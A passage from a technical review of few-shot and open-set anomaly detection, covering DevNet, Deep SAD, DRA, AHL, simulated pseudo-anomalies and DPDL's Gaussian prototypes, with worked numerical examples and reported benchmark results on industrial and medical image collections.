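With μ = 0 and σ = 1, a normal example with a raw score of 0.5 has a loss of 0.5, and an anomaly with a raw score of 2 has a loss of 5 − 2 = 3. Raising the anomaly's score to 5 or more would bring its loss to zero. Normal examples incur a loss on either side of the mean, so a normal example with a score of −0.5 also has a loss of 0.5. Anomalies have to score above the mean, so an anomaly with a score of −2 has a loss of 5 − (−2) = 7.

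Fixing μ at 0 and σ at 1 would give almost the same loss as computing them from 5,000 random draws, because the mean of the draws typically differs from zero by only about 0.014. Pang and colleagues chose the normal distribution because earlier research had found that it fits many detectors' scores well. They also argue that it makes scores easy to interpret, since a normally distributed value lies more than 5 standard deviations from the mean only about six times in ten million.

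That interpretation needs care because the loss doesn't make the scores of normal examples follow a bell curve. The loss is lowest when they all score exactly μ. A factory should therefore set its threshold using the scores of good parts held out of training, rather than a table of the normal distribution.

DevNet shows the network each labelled anomaly many times, because labelled anomalies make up half of every training batch. The 2021 version for images trains on 1,000 batches of 48 images, so with ten labelled anomalies, the network sees each one about 2,400 times. This repetition gives the ten images a strong influence on training, but it also gives the network many chances to memorise them.

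### What each loss assumes about unseen anomalies

Pang and colleagues argued in 2019 that DevNet can detect previously unknown anomalies because it learns what normal data have in common and gives a high score to anything that departs from it, but the loss doesn't guarantee that every departure will get a high score.

Suppose a network has two features, good parts lie around (0, 0) and labelled scratches lie around (5, 0). A score equal to the first feature satisfies DevNet's loss, since good parts score about 0 and scratches about 5. But a dent at (0, 5) scores 0, like a good part, and a dent at (−5, 0) scores −5, which ranks it as more normal than the good parts. By contrast, the distance from (0, 0) is about 5 for the scratches and 5 for both dents.

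In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) describe the same difference geometrically. With a linear score, all points on one side of a flat boundary (a half-space) count as normal, however far away they are, while with a distance score only points inside a ball around the centre do.

The ball is less reliable than this suggests, because training also changes the features. If good parts vary slightly along the second feature, the network can lower Deep SAD's loss by shrinking that feature, which also moves the dent at (0, 5) towards the centre. The loss does not penalise this, because the training data contain no dents. Deep SAD therefore assumes that the trained network still responds to whatever makes a dent unusual. DevNet needs that response to raise the score, as the response to a scratch does.

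Ruff and colleagues compared the two shapes by testing their hypersphere classifier, a revised Deep SAD that accepts points in a ball, against an ordinary classifier, which accepts points in a half-space. The training anomalies were photographs from other collections and included none of the test classes. On CIFAR-10, the mean AUROC was 0.961 for the ordinary classifier, 0.959 for the hypersphere classifier and 0.945 for the original Deep SAD. On 30 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the values were 0.977, 0.973 and 0.967, in the same order.

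A half-space can therefore generalise very well to unseen classes, probably because varied photographs differ from the normal class in many ways and so leave few directions uncovered. But training anomalies from a single class also worked surprisingly well. The researchers suggest this is because every natural photograph contains unusual detail at several scales. The ball outperformed the half-space once they had blurred the training anomalies enough, and also on handwritten digits. In all these tests an anomaly was a different kind of object, so the results give little evidence about whether training on scratches helps detect dents.

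### Scoring patches instead of whole images

Pang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Few-shot Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks*, adapted DevNet to images with local defects. A photograph labelled as anomalous may have a scratch in one small area and look normal everywhere else. Multiple-instance learning handles these whole-image labels by treating each photograph as a bag of patches and assuming that an anomalous bag contains at least some anomalous patches.

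The image version of DevNet computes a score for every patch and averages only the K highest:

s_K(x) = (sum of the K highest patch scores) / K.

By default, K is 10% of the patches. This average replaces s(x) in the deviation loss.

Suppose a photograph has 200 patches, ten of which show a scratch and score 10, while the others score 0. The average over all patches is 0.5, which gives a loss of 4.5. The average over the top 20 is 5, which gives a loss of zero. If training used the average over all patches, it could also lower the loss by raising the scores of undamaged patches, even though identical patches occur in good parts. In photographs of good parts, the top 10% of patches contain the harmless details that look most like defects, and training lowers their scores.

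Pang and colleagues compared this design with a version that gives each image one score. With ten labelled anomalies in the general setting, patch scoring raised the mean AUROC on MVTec AD from 0.921 to 0.945. The gain was much larger on carpet, from 0.696 to 0.867. But AUROC fell from 0.922 to 0.866 on pills and from 0.913 to 0.860 on toothbrushes. Applying the loss to every patch separately gave only 0.614 on carpet, which supports selecting patches.

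The paper also argues theoretically that patch selection helps with unseen anomalies. It defines open-space risk as the share of the region accepted as normal that lies away from all the training data. Whole-image training treats undamaged patches of scratched parts as anomalous, which shrinks the accepted region. Selecting patches avoids this, so the region grows and, according to the paper, the risk falls. However, the risk falls only if most of the added region lies close to known normal data, and it could rise if selection also makes the detector accept more unfamiliar inputs.

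### The open-set experiment

The 2021 paper introduced the test that later became the hard setting. Pang and colleagues ran it with ten labels on six image collections, which gave 30 test datasets, one for each seen class. They compared DevNet with four detectors:

- KDAD, the normal-only baseline, trains a second network to reproduce a pretrained network's features on normal images and scores an image by the mismatch.
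- Deep SAD uses the same ResNet-18 backbone as DevNet.
- FLOS is a classifier with the same network as DevNet but a different loss, the focal loss, which concentrates on examples that the classifier gets wrong.
- MINNS is a multiple-instance classifier.

The table gives the mean AUROC for each collection.

| Collection | Test datasets | KDAD | Deep SAD | FLOS | MINNS | DevNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
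| Carpet | 5 | 0.779 | 0.727 | 0.761 | 0.800 | 0.847 |
| Metal nut | 4 | 0.734 | 0.696 | 0.922 | 0.958 | 0.965 |
| AITEX | 6 | 0.580 | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.632 | 0.683 |
| Hyper-Kvasir | 4 | 0.403 | 0.630 | 0.786 | 0.608 | 0.822 |
| ELPV | 2 | 0.737 | 0.588 | 0.646 | 0.663 | 0.702 |
| Mastcam | 9 | 0.644 | 0.506 | 0.616 | 0.603 | 0.588 |

DevNet beat KDAD on 19 of the 30 datasets, while Deep SAD beat KDAD on only seven. Four of each method's wins came from Hyper-Kvasir, where KDAD did worse than chance. On the other 26 datasets, DevNet beat KDAD 15 times and Deep SAD did so three times. Pang and colleagues report that DevNet's advantage over KDAD is statistically significant (p = 0.014). However, their test treats the 30 datasets as independent, and datasets from the same collection share many of their images.

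DevNet scores patches and Deep SAD doesn't, so Deep SAD's poor results may not be due to scoring by distance. Comparing DevNet with FLOS is a fairer test of the deviation loss, because the two differ only in their loss. DevNet did better on 18 datasets and FLOS on 11, seven of them from Mastcam, and they tied on one. The deviation loss therefore seems to help with unseen defects on most of these collections, but much less consistently than the comparison with Deep SAD suggests.

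Averages over a whole dataset can also hide how strongly the results depend on which class supplies the labels. On ELPV, DevNet scored 0.804 and KDAD 0.679 when the labelled defects came from polycrystalline solar cells. When they came from monocrystalline cells, DevNet scored 0.599 and KDAD 0.796. A factory with only one kind of labelled defect wouldn't know in advance which method would score higher.

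What DevNet learned from labelled anomalies carried over well to unseen types on three collections and poorly on the other three. Compared with the general setting, its mean fell by less than 0.03 on carpet, metal nuts and Hyper-Kvasir, but it fell from 0.887 to 0.683 on AITEX, from 0.790 to 0.588 on Mastcam and from 0.846 to 0.702 on ELPV. KDAD uses no labels, and its means in the two settings differ by less than 0.01 on every collection, so the two test sets are about equally hard for it.

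### Tests in 2026

Researchers still use and adapt both methods. *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection* combines DevNet with networks pretrained on point clouds, which are sets of points that represent an object's surface. *TripletAD* (2026) trains a network on groups of three examples that include both an anomaly and a normal example, so that the network learns their relative order. It then adds a unit that computes a score.

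*Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested 36 methods on 61 datasets. On tabular data with labels for 1% of the anomalies, DevNet had the highest mean area under the precision–recall curve of the 16 methods in the main comparison, at 0.555. Deep SAD reached 0.379, barely above the median of 0.365 for detectors that use no labels. On images, DevNet reached 0.459, while Deep SAD, at 0.268, fell below the no-label median of 0.360. When all the training anomalies on tabular data had labels, Deep SAD overtook DevNet, with 0.813 against 0.722.

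Yao and colleagues then varied the share of test anomalies that came from unseen classes, using the same six collections as the 2021 experiment. In one arrangement, the labelled anomalies were far from the normal data and the unseen ones were close to it. DevNet was among the best methods when every test anomaly came from a seen class, but it did much worse as the share from unseen classes grew. At moderate shares, it fell behind general-purpose classifiers based on decision trees and tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained to predict labels in new tables from a set of examples. When the labelled anomalies were close to the normal data, DevNet trailed the foundation models even with no unseen classes.

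The researchers also plotted the scores for metal nuts, with half of the test anomalies coming from unseen classes. DevNet gave high scores to the seen anomalies but scored the unseen ones near zero, which is where its loss places normal data. The same failure occurs with the dent at (0, 5) in the two-feature example. LimiX, one of the foundation models, gave high scores to both kinds of anomaly.

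This contrasts with the mean AUROC of 0.965 that DevNet achieved on unseen metal-nut defects in 2021. The benchmark cites the 2019 version of DevNet and gives every method the same precomputed features, so it probably omits patch scoring and any retraining of the image network. The plot also shows a deliberately difficult case, with obvious anomalies in training and subtle ones in the test, whereas the 2021 score is an average over using each of the four defect classes in turn as the source of labels.

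## Training on simulated anomalies

A detector such as DevNet can miss unseen defects if it learns to respond only to traits that its labelled examples share. One remedy is to train it on many kinds of artificial anomalies, called pseudo-anomalies, as well as the real ones. The pseudo-anomalies need not look like real defects. A detector that has learned to flag many kinds of departure from a good part may also flag a dent, even if its training data included no dents.

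Uniform random points mostly fall far from normal data when there are hundreds of features, so image detectors usually train on altered photographs of good parts or on pictures from another dataset. Ding and colleagues used both sources in DRA. For the industrial and Martian images, they adapted CutMix, a technique that pastes a rectangle from one image into another. Their version copies a random rectangle, changes its colours and pastes it elsewhere in the same photograph:

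x̃ = T(C(R ⊙ x)) + (1 − T(R)) ⊙ x.

Here x is a normal image, and R is a mask that equals 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside it. C changes the colours, T moves the rectangle, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term is the pasted patch, and the second is the rest of the photograph. The result might show a defect-free metal nut with a discoloured piece of metal in the wrong place. For the three medical datasets, the researchers instead used images from LAG, a database for detecting glaucoma, an eye disease.

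### DRA's four heads

DRA computes features with ResNet-18 and passes them to four small scoring networks, called heads, each with its own weights. It trains the heads and ResNet-18 together, using DevNet's deviation loss.

| Head | What it scores | Anomalies in its training | Effect on the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Patches, averaging the highest 10% of scores | Labelled anomalies | Added |
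| Pseudo | Patches, averaging the highest 10% of scores | Pseudo-anomalies | Added |
| Residual | Differences from a reference, averaging the highest 10% of scores | Both | Added |
| Normality | The average of all patches | Both | Subtracted |

With separate heads, the detector doesn't have to fit scratches and pasted rectangles into one pattern. Ding and colleagues also tried a single classifier with classes for normal images, seen anomalies and pseudo-anomalies, but it did worse than DRA on industrial, Martian and medical images.

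The residual head uses the differences between an image's features and those of normal images. The researchers pick five normal training images at random and average their feature maps position by position to get a reference map, M_r. For every image x, the head receives M_r − M_x, where M_x is the image's own feature map. Suppose a feature averages 0.2 at the rim of a good nut and 0.9 near the hole. A value of 0.9 then gives a residual of −0.7 at the rim and zero near the hole. A head that scored each patch by its raw features alone would be less able to distinguish these two cases.

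This comparison should work best if parts always lie in the same position. If nuts lie at random angles, the average blurs their edges, and good nuts can have large residuals too. In the final version, Ding and colleagues also mixed some pseudo-anomalies into the reference images because, as they report in an appendix, this improved the results.

The normality head covers the whole image because normal appearance, unlike a scratch, isn't confined to a few patches. A high score from this head is evidence against an anomaly, so its training reverses the roles in the deviation loss. The target score is 5 or more for normal images and about 0 for anomalies.

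### One photograph from features to score

Suppose the factory photographs a dented nut, and DRA has trained only on scratches and pasted rectangles. ResNet-18 turns the 448 by 448 pixel photograph into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, each with 512 features.

The seen head scores all 196 patches and averages the highest 10%. The dent doesn't look much like a scratch, so the average might be only 0.4. The pseudo head does the same with its own weights and might reach 2.1, because a dent, like a pasted rectangle, interrupts the surface. The residual head subtracts the photograph's feature map from the reference map and might give the differences a score of 3.0. The normality head averages the 196 feature vectors into one and might score it at 3.5, since most of the nut is undamaged. The total is

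0.4 + 2.1 + 3.0 − 3.5 = 2.0.

DRA repeats the calculation with the photograph at another size so that it can detect both large and small defects. If the second total is 1.4, the final anomaly score is the mean of the two totals, 1.7. A good nut might score 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 − 4.9 = −4.3 at the first size. The dented nut therefore ranks as more anomalous, although the head trained on real defects gave it a low score.

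The sum weights all four heads equally, so an unusual reflection that raises the pseudo head's score on a good part raises the total as much as a real defect would.

### What each head contributes

Ding and colleagues measured each head's contribution by training versions of DRA without some of the heads. The table shows the mean AUROC in the hard setting with ten labelled anomalies.

| Heads | Carpet | AITEX | ELPV | Hyper-Kvasir |
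|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen only | 0.788 | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.806 |
| Seen and pseudo | 0.824 | 0.706 | 0.739 | 0.730 |
| Seen, pseudo and residual | 0.879 | 0.728 | 0.746 | 0.727 |
| Seen, pseudo and normality | 0.899 | 0.703 | 0.744 | 0.835 |
| All four | 0.935 | 0.733 | 0.766 | 0.844 |

Pseudo-anomalies raised the AUROC for unseen classes by 0.019 to 0.043 on the three industrial collections. On the digestive tract images of Hyper-Kvasir, they lowered it by 0.076, with a drop whichever of the four classes supplied the labels. Ding and colleagues suggest that the pseudo-anomalies may have differed too much from the real lesions. The normality head made up for the loss, but the residual head alone did not.

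None of these versions combines the residual and normality heads with real anomalies only, so the full model's 0.844 on Hyper-Kvasir isn't evidence that pseudo-anomalies helped there. Those two heads may have raised the score by more than the pseudo-anomalies lowered it.

The researchers also trained the full model with different pseudo-anomalies. CutPaste-Scar, one of the alternatives, pastes a thin strip instead of a larger rectangle.

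| Source of pseudo-anomalies | Carpet | AITEX | ELPV | Hyper-Kvasir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 0.935 | 0.733 | 0.766 | 0.751 |
| CutPaste-Scar | 0.850 | 0.611 | 0.710 | 0.824 |
| CutMix and CutPaste-Scar | 0.922 | 0.645 | 0.715 | 0.739 |
| MVTec AD photographs | 0.749 | 0.712 | 0.646 | 0.833 |
| LAG eye images | 0.779 | 0.633 | 0.676 | 0.844 |

CutMix was best on all three industrial collections, but on Hyper-Kvasir it gave 0.751, well below the 0.806 that the seen head reached alone. Ding and colleagues attribute LAG's success there to features more relevant to medicine, but photographs of industrial products did almost as well, at 0.833, so medical relevance can't explain much of the advantage. The experiments didn't test why CutMix did badly, but it may be because folds and colour changes are normal in the digestive tract, so a discoloured patch of tissue isn't a useful example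 of an anomaly.

The choice of source for the simulated anomalies changed the AUROC by more than 0.1 on every dataset. A factory whose only photographs of defects show scratches would have to guess which source suits its parts.

Pseudo-anomalies alone don't account for DRA's results. SAOE, tested in the same experiments, also trains on altered images and on images from outside datasets, but it uses a single classifier for normal images, seen anomalies and pseudo-anomalies. In the hard setting with ten labels, DRA scored higher than SAOE on five of the six collections, including carpet (0.935 to 0.762). On the sixth, Mastcam, they were nearly equal, at 0.695 for DRA and 0.697 for SAOE. DRA also outscored DevNet on every collection except metal nuts, where it scored 0.945 and DevNet scored 0.965.

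The extra heads need enough normal data. On the toothbrush dataset, which has only 60 normal training images, DRA scored 0.826 in the general setting with ten labels, below the 0.900 scored by the plain classifier FLOS. Ding and colleagues recommend a lighter network for such small datasets.

### AHL rehearses the open-set test

DRA trains on pseudo-anomalies, but its training objective doesn't measure how well it detects types of anomaly it hasn't trained on. Anomaly Heterogeneity Learning (AHL), by Zhu and colleagues, splits the training data so that each training round ends with a small open-set test. It starts from the features of an existing detector, such as DRA or DevNet.

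First, AHL divides the normal examples into three clusters of similar images. In the factory example, these might be nuts photographed in bright light, in dim light and at an angle. AHL then builds seven practice datasets. For six of them, it picks two clusters at random and puts one in a support set for training and the other in a query set for testing. The seventh uses all the normal examples, split at random between the two sets.

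Next, AHL adds anomalies to the support and query sets. With ten labelled anomalies, five go into the support set and the other five go only into the query set. AHL also adds pseudo-anomalies made with CutMix, CutPaste or the random masks of DRAEM, a normal-only detector. The two sets use different techniques, so a model trained on CutMix rectangles might be tested on DRAEM's irregular blotches. The paper is inconsistent about whether the sets share real anomalies. In the main text, Zhu and colleagues keep them separate, but in the appendix they also put the five support anomalies into the query set.

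AHL then trains seven base models, each on one support set, with the deviation loss. An eighth model, the unified model, has the same architecture and learns from how well the base models do on their query sets. Its weights θ change according to

θ ← θ − α∇ Σᵢ wᵢ Lᵢ,

where Lᵢ is the loss of base model i on its query set, wᵢ is the importance of that model and α is the step size. All seven base models then copy the unified model's new weights, and the cycle starts again. The unified model thus moves towards weights from which a little training on one sample of the data also helps with another. After training, AHL discards the base models and uses only the unified one.

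The importance weights reduce the influence of base models that generalise poorly:

wᵢ = exp(−rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ).

Here rᵢ is an estimate of model i's generalisation error. With only two base models, whose errors were 0.5 and 1.5, the weights would be about 0.73 and 0.27. To estimate the error, AHL trains a small network to predict each model's next anomaly scores from its scores in the last five passes through the data. It then computes the squared difference between the predicted scores and the true labels, excluding the normal examples the model trained on. Anomalies the model did not train on count twice as much as other examples. Zhu and colleagues reason that a model that generalises well should give consistently accurate scores as training proceeds.

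The training task only partly resembles the real one. In the hard setting, if the ten labelled anomalies are all scratches, the five in the query set are new photographs of scratches. Only the pseudo-anomalies differ in kind between training and testing, so all practice on unseen types comes from simulation. In the general setting, the ten labelled anomalies usually span several classes, and the query set may by chance contain a real type that the support set lacks.

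When there is only one labelled anomaly, AHL can't hold it out for testing, so Zhu and colleagues put that image in both the support and query sets. The query set then contains normal data and pseudo-anomalies that are new to the model, but its real anomaly is one the model has already seen.

### How much the rehearsal helps

The table shows the mean AUROC that Zhu and colleagues report for unseen classes in the hard setting. They reran DRA, so its values differ slightly from the original ones.

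| Collection | DRA, ten labels | AHL with DRA, ten labels | DRA, one label | AHL with DRA, one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 0.940 | 0.949 | 0.905 | 0.932 |
| Metal nut | 0.968 | 0.971 | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| AITEX | 0.733 | 0.747 | 0.696 | 0.707 |
| ELPV | 0.771 | 0.788 | 0.722 | 0.740 |
| Mastcam | 0.704 | 0.721 | 0.658 | 0.673 |
| Hyper-Kvasir | 0.822 | 0.854 | 0.699 | 0.706 |

AHL improved on DRA and DevNet in all twelve comparisons with each, but the gains were small. Averaged over the six collections, AHL added 0.015 to DRA's AUROC with ten labels and 0.014 with one. The largest gain, 0.032 on Hyper-Kvasir, is partly due to a weak rerun of DRA. Measured against DRA's original score of 0.844, the gain is 0.010.

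AHL gained about as much with one labelled anomaly as with ten, even though only the ten-label version can hold back real anomalies for its rehearsal. This suggests that the held-back anomalies contribute little, at least when they belong to the same class as the others. Adding labels helped much more than AHL did. Increasing the number of labelled anomalies from one to ten, all of the same class, raised DRA's average on unseen classes by 0.054.

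Zhu and colleagues ran an ablation study in the hard setting with ten labels on four collections. It shows how much of AHL's gain comes from simpler changes.

| Detector | Carpet | AITEX | ELPV | Hyper-Kvasir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRA | 0.940 | 0.733 | 0.771 | 0.822 |
| Several DRA models with different random starts | 0.947 | 0.733 | 0.779 | 0.829 |
| DRA with AHL's practice datasets only | 0.943 | 0.739 | 0.784 | 0.847 |
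| AHL with simpler importance weights | 0.951 | 0.720 | 0.779 | 0.838 |
| Full AHL | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.788 | 0.854 |

On average, the practice datasets alone, without the unified model, produced about two-thirds of the gain. Combining several DRA models with different random starts produced almost a third. When AHL weighted its base models more simply, by their accuracy on the training data outside the support set, it did worse than the practice datasets alone on three of the four collections. The rehearsal therefore helps only with careful weighting, and its own contribution averages less than 0.01.

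### Can simulations cover the unknown?

Wang and colleagues object to both methods in their 2025 paper on DPDL, a detector that concentrates on describing normal data. They argue that simulated anomalies cover only a fraction of the possible ones, because real anomalies vary so much in scale and structure, and that simulations inherit the biases of the training data. For example, when DRA's version of CutMix pastes a rectangle from a good nut elsewhere, it can't produce the texture of rust, because the rectangle contains only the texture of good metal. Wang and colleagues conclude that it is better to draw a tight boundary around the normal data than to guess what anomalies lie outside it.

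According to Lau and colleagues, synthetic anomalies should teach a detector to treat regions without data as anomalous. On this view, simulation doesn't have to imitate unknown anomalies. A pasted rectangle is useful if it helps the detector learn the boundary around the data for good nuts, even if no real nut has such a defect. Tightening the boundary and simulating anomalies then serve the same purpose. DPDL does both, because Wang and colleagues train it with CutMix pseudo-anomalies. Its results therefore can't show that a detector does better without simulation.

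But success on synthetic anomalies is only weak evidence that a detector will succeed on real ones. Lau and colleagues found that their detectors separated normal data from known and synthetic anomalies almost perfectly in validation, yet sometimes did badly on unknown anomalies. The detectors did worst on the harmful requests in AdvBench. Similarly, a factory's detector could get an excellent result on held-out pseudo-anomalies and still miss the dents.

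Evidence from a real inspection task supports both the objection and the reply. *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers* (Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,085 photographs of reusable containers, 1,156 of which show defects. Even the good containers show wear and discolouration. The researchers made synthetic defects by filling irregular shapes with foreign textures, then trained a linear classifier to separate them from good containers.

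On real defects, the classifier reached an AUROC of only 0.70. Adding 5% of the real defects to its training data raised this to 0.81, and adding 10% raised it to 0.88. On the textures in MVTec AD, such as carpet and leather, the same approach had scored 0.995 with synthetic defects alone and 0.994 with 10% of the real ones, so the failure on containers could not have been predicted from the benchmark results.

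To find out why, Wahyudi and colleagues measured whether synthetic and real defects change the features in the same direction. Let d_real be the mean difference between defective and good images, and d_syn the mean difference between synthetic images and their originals. The angle θ between them satisfies

cos θ = (d_syn · d_real) / (‖d_syn‖ ‖d_real‖).

An angle of 0° means the two directions are the same, and 90° means they are unrelated. The angle was 42° for MVTec AD textures, 65° for MVTec AD objects and 73° for the containers. At 73°, a synthetic container defect that shifted the features by 1 unit moved them only about 0.29 units (cos 73°) in the direction of the average real defect. Two random halves of the real container defects differed by 23°, so variation among real defects explains only part of the 73° angle. The results suggest a link between angle and AUROC, but three groups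 are too few to confirm it. A single average direction also can't represent very different defects well.

Synthetic defects were much more useful inside normal-only detectors. DRAEM and two similar detectors use them as a training signal. DRAEM, for example, learns to restore a damaged image and locate the damage. With standard random noise, all three scored 0.87 to 0.90 on the containers, while the classifier scored 0.65 with DRAEM's version of that noise. Across ten kinds of noise, none gave results reliably different from the standard one. Wahyudi and colleagues infer that synthetic defects may only need to differ from good parts for these detectors, which agrees with the reply by Lau and colleagues. The comparison with the classifier is imperfect, however, because the classifier was linear and used fixed features, while the three detectors are larger networks with different designs.

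### Newer ways to simulate anomalies

Many recent methods alter features instead of images. OUTPOST, the graph detector that Hossain and colleagues built for their audit, creates anomalies by moving labelled ones further from the normal data. If z is the feature vector of an anomaly and z̄ is the mean vector of normal nodes, the new anomaly lies at

z̄ + η(z − z̄),

with η drawn at random between 1.2 and 2. OUTPOST also averages labelled anomalies with one another to fill the space between them.

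Both steps produce examples close to the directions the labelled anomalies already cover. If good parts lie at (0, 0) and scratches at (5, 0), the new anomalies lie between (6, 0) and (10, 0), and averaging scratches gives (5, 0) again. Neither step produces anything near a dent at (0, 5). This is the inherited bias that Wang and colleagues describe. *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection* also adds simulated anomalies to the few seen ones, then scores an object by its relative distance from the normal and anomalous examples.

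*IMPACT* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from normal examples instead. It works with time series, for which techniques designed for images can produce impossible data. For example, flipping part of a heart recording violates the heart's physiology. The method first estimates how much each training example helps the detector on validation data. It then picks the normal examples that help least, assuming they lie near the boundary between normal and anomalous. Finally, it shifts their features in the direction that would most increase the validation loss if they were still labelled normal, and labels the shifted examples as anomalies.

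Zhou and colleagues tested this on four collections in the hard setting, with ten labels. The table compares IMPACT with DRA and with the best other method on each collection.

| Collection | DRA | Best other method | IMPACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen movements for letters | 0.727 | 0.763 | 0.819 |
| Spoken digits | 0.459 | 0.642 | 0.662 |
| Heart recordings | 0.562 | 0.616 | 0.625 |
| Brain recordings of seizures | 0.577 | 0.697 | 0.757 |

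IMPACT had the highest mean on all four collections, but its lead on heart recordings was smaller than the variation between runs. Two features of the experiment also make it hard to attribute its results to the simulated anomalies. First, the researchers deliberately left some unlabelled anomalies among the normal training data, and IMPACT looks for these and relabels those it finds. According to the problem statement, they may belong to unseen classes, so IMPACT could have learned from real examples of the types it was tested on. Second, DevNet scored almost exactly 0.5 on all four collections, which suggests that it failed to train properly and that some of the comparisons were too easy.

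Generative models can make more realistic defects, but these may not be new kinds of defects. *Few-Shot Anomaly-Driven Generation for Anomaly Classification and Segmentation* (2025) uses a few real anomalies to guide a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise. The generated defects helped DRAEM mark defective areas better. In the factory, though, a generator guided by ten scratches would mainly produce more scratches.

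*DPA* (2026) transfers defects between products. Its generator learns from the anomalies of some products and creates 2,000 defective images of another product that it has no real anomalies for. A detector trained on these images is then tested on that product's real defects. This approach would suit a factory that starts making a new nut and already has photographs of dented screws. The method helps less with defects that nobody has photographed on any product.

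Training on artificial images can also lead a detector to learn the wrong features. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) describes a method that inserts generated objects into street scenes. It warns that a detector may learn to recognise the unnatural way an object fits its surroundings instead of the object itself, so the method blends each object into the scene. CutMix carries the same risk because a detector can learn to find the straight edges of its rectangles, which a dent does not have.

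## Describing normal data by prototypes

Simulating anomalies exposes a detector to more of what can go wrong. The opposite strategy is to describe normal data so tightly that any anomaly falls outside the description. A narrow enough description of a good nut excludes dents as well as scratches, even if nobody anticipated dents.

Good parts also vary. Nuts may lie face up or face down, and a single description wide enough for both may also cover things that are neither. Many detectors therefore use several prototypes, each a learned reference point or distribution that represents one pattern of normal data, such as nuts lying face up.

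### Why one centre can fail

Suppose a feature is close to −3 for half of the good parts and close to +3 for the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. An anomaly has the value 0. The mean of the good parts is also 0, so a detector that scores parts by their distance from the mean gives the anomaly the lowest possible score.

Fitting a single Gaussian doesn't help. Its variance is 3² + 0.5² = 9.25, so its standard deviation is about 3.04. Its density is 0.13 at 0 but only 0.08 at −3 and +3, which makes the anomaly the most typical value of all. With two narrow Gaussians, each with half the weight, the density at 0 is

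1/(0.5√(2π)) × exp(−3² / (2 × 0.5²)) ≈ 0.80 × e⁻¹⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁸,

compared with about 0.4 at −3 and +3. The anomaly is now far outside the description.

Deep SAD has only one centre, but it can sometimes avoid this problem because its network changes the features. A network that computes the absolute value of the feature sends both groups of good parts to about 3 and leaves the anomaly at 0, so a centre at 3 works well. But a network can also bring the good parts close to a centre by shrinking the feature until −3, 0 and +3 almost coincide, which hides the anomaly. With two prototypes, the network doesn't need to merge the groups.

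### DPDL's 32 prototypes

DPDL (Distribution Prototype Diffusion Learning), which Wang and colleagues introduced in their 2025 paper, describes normal data with 32 Gaussian prototypes. Prototype c has a mean vector μ_c, a variance for each feature, collected in σ_c, and a weight α_c. Together the prototypes form the mixture

φ(y) = Σ_c α_c N(y; μ_c, σ_c),

where N is the Gaussian density. Training adjusts all three kinds of parameter.

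DPDL first uses ResNet-18 to turn each photograph into a feature vector. It then learns the prototypes and a rule that maps normal features to them. Each depends on the other, so DPDL starts from a codebook, a list of 32 vectors fitted to the normal features. Fitting assigns each normal example to the nearest vector and adjusts the vectors to reduce the average squared distance between them. The codebook supplies the prototypes' initial means, and every variance starts at 1. Wang and colleagues observed that starting this way made training faster.

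Thirty-two prototypes is a lot for some datasets. The carpet category has 280 normal training images, about nine per prototype, and BrainMRI has 73, between two and three per prototype.

### The Schrödinger bridge

DPDL moves normal features to the prototypes with a Schrödinger bridge, which is roughly a random version of optimal transport. *Gaussian entropic optimal transport* (2024) describes optimal transport as finding the most efficient way to transform one probability distribution into another.

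Suppose half of the normal features lie at 1 and half at 9, the prototypes are at 0 and 10, and the cost of moving a feature is half the squared distance. Moving the features at 1 to 0 and those at 9 to 10 costs 0.5 per feature. Moving the features at 1 to 10 and those at 9 to 0 costs 40.5 per feature, so the first plan is better.

The random version minimises

average of ½‖z₀ − z₁‖² + ε × KL(π ‖ p₀ × p₁).

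Here z₀ is a starting point, z₁ is its destination, and π is the plan that pairs them. The KL term measures how far the plan departs from random pairing, so a larger ε gives a more random plan. In the example, about 12% of the features take the long route when ε is 20, and almost none do when ε is 0.001, the value DPDL uses.

This plan specifies only where each feature starts and ends. The Schrödinger bridge also describes the path between those points. Of all random processes with the required starting and final distributions, it is the one closest to Brownian motion, the random jitter of a particle in a fluid.

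Computing a bridge usually takes several large neural networks. DPDL adapts a much faster method from Korotin, Gushchin and Burnaev (2023), in *Light Schrödinger Bridge*, which represents the bridge with a mixture of Gaussians and can run in minutes on an ordinary processor. For an input x, the method draws the destination from Gaussians centred at

r_k + S_k x,

where r_k is the centre of component k and the matrix S_k depends on the component's spread. Components that lie in the same direction as x get more weight.

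This formula accepts any input, including anomalies. With equally weighted components centred at −3 and +3, an input of 0 is equally likely to end up near either one, where it looks normal. The bridge therefore can't detect anomalies by itself, so DPDL needs another way to separate them from normal data.

### Driving labelled anomalies away

DPDL tries to do this with a loss that has opposite signs for normal examples and labelled anomalies. The loss uses the quantity

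ϖ(x) = ∫ exp(⟨x, y⟩ / ε) φ(y) dy,

where ⟨x, y⟩ is the inner product of two vectors. With N normal examples xᵢ, M labelled anomalies aⱼ and C prototypes, the two parts are

L_normal = (1/N) Σᵢ log ϖ(xᵢ) − (1/C) Σ_c log φ(μ_c),

L_anomaly = (1/C) Σ_c log φ(μ_c) − (1/M) Σⱼ log ϖ(aⱼ).

Wang and colleagues intend the first part to draw normal examples to the prototypes and the second to push anomalies away. But the total training loss adds the two parts with equal weight, so the prototype terms cancel and leave

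(1/N) Σᵢ log ϖ(xᵢ) − (1/M) Σⱼ log ϖ(aⱼ).

Minimising this lowers ϖ for normal examples and raises it for anomalies. But ϖ(x) is large when x points towards a prototype, so the formula, taken literally, does the reverse of what the researchers intend. In the example with two narrow Gaussians at −3 and +3, and with ε = 1 to keep the numbers small, log ϖ is about 9.4 for the good parts and 0 for the anomaly. The remaining loss would fall if the good parts moved towards 0 and the anomaly moved outwards to the prototypes.

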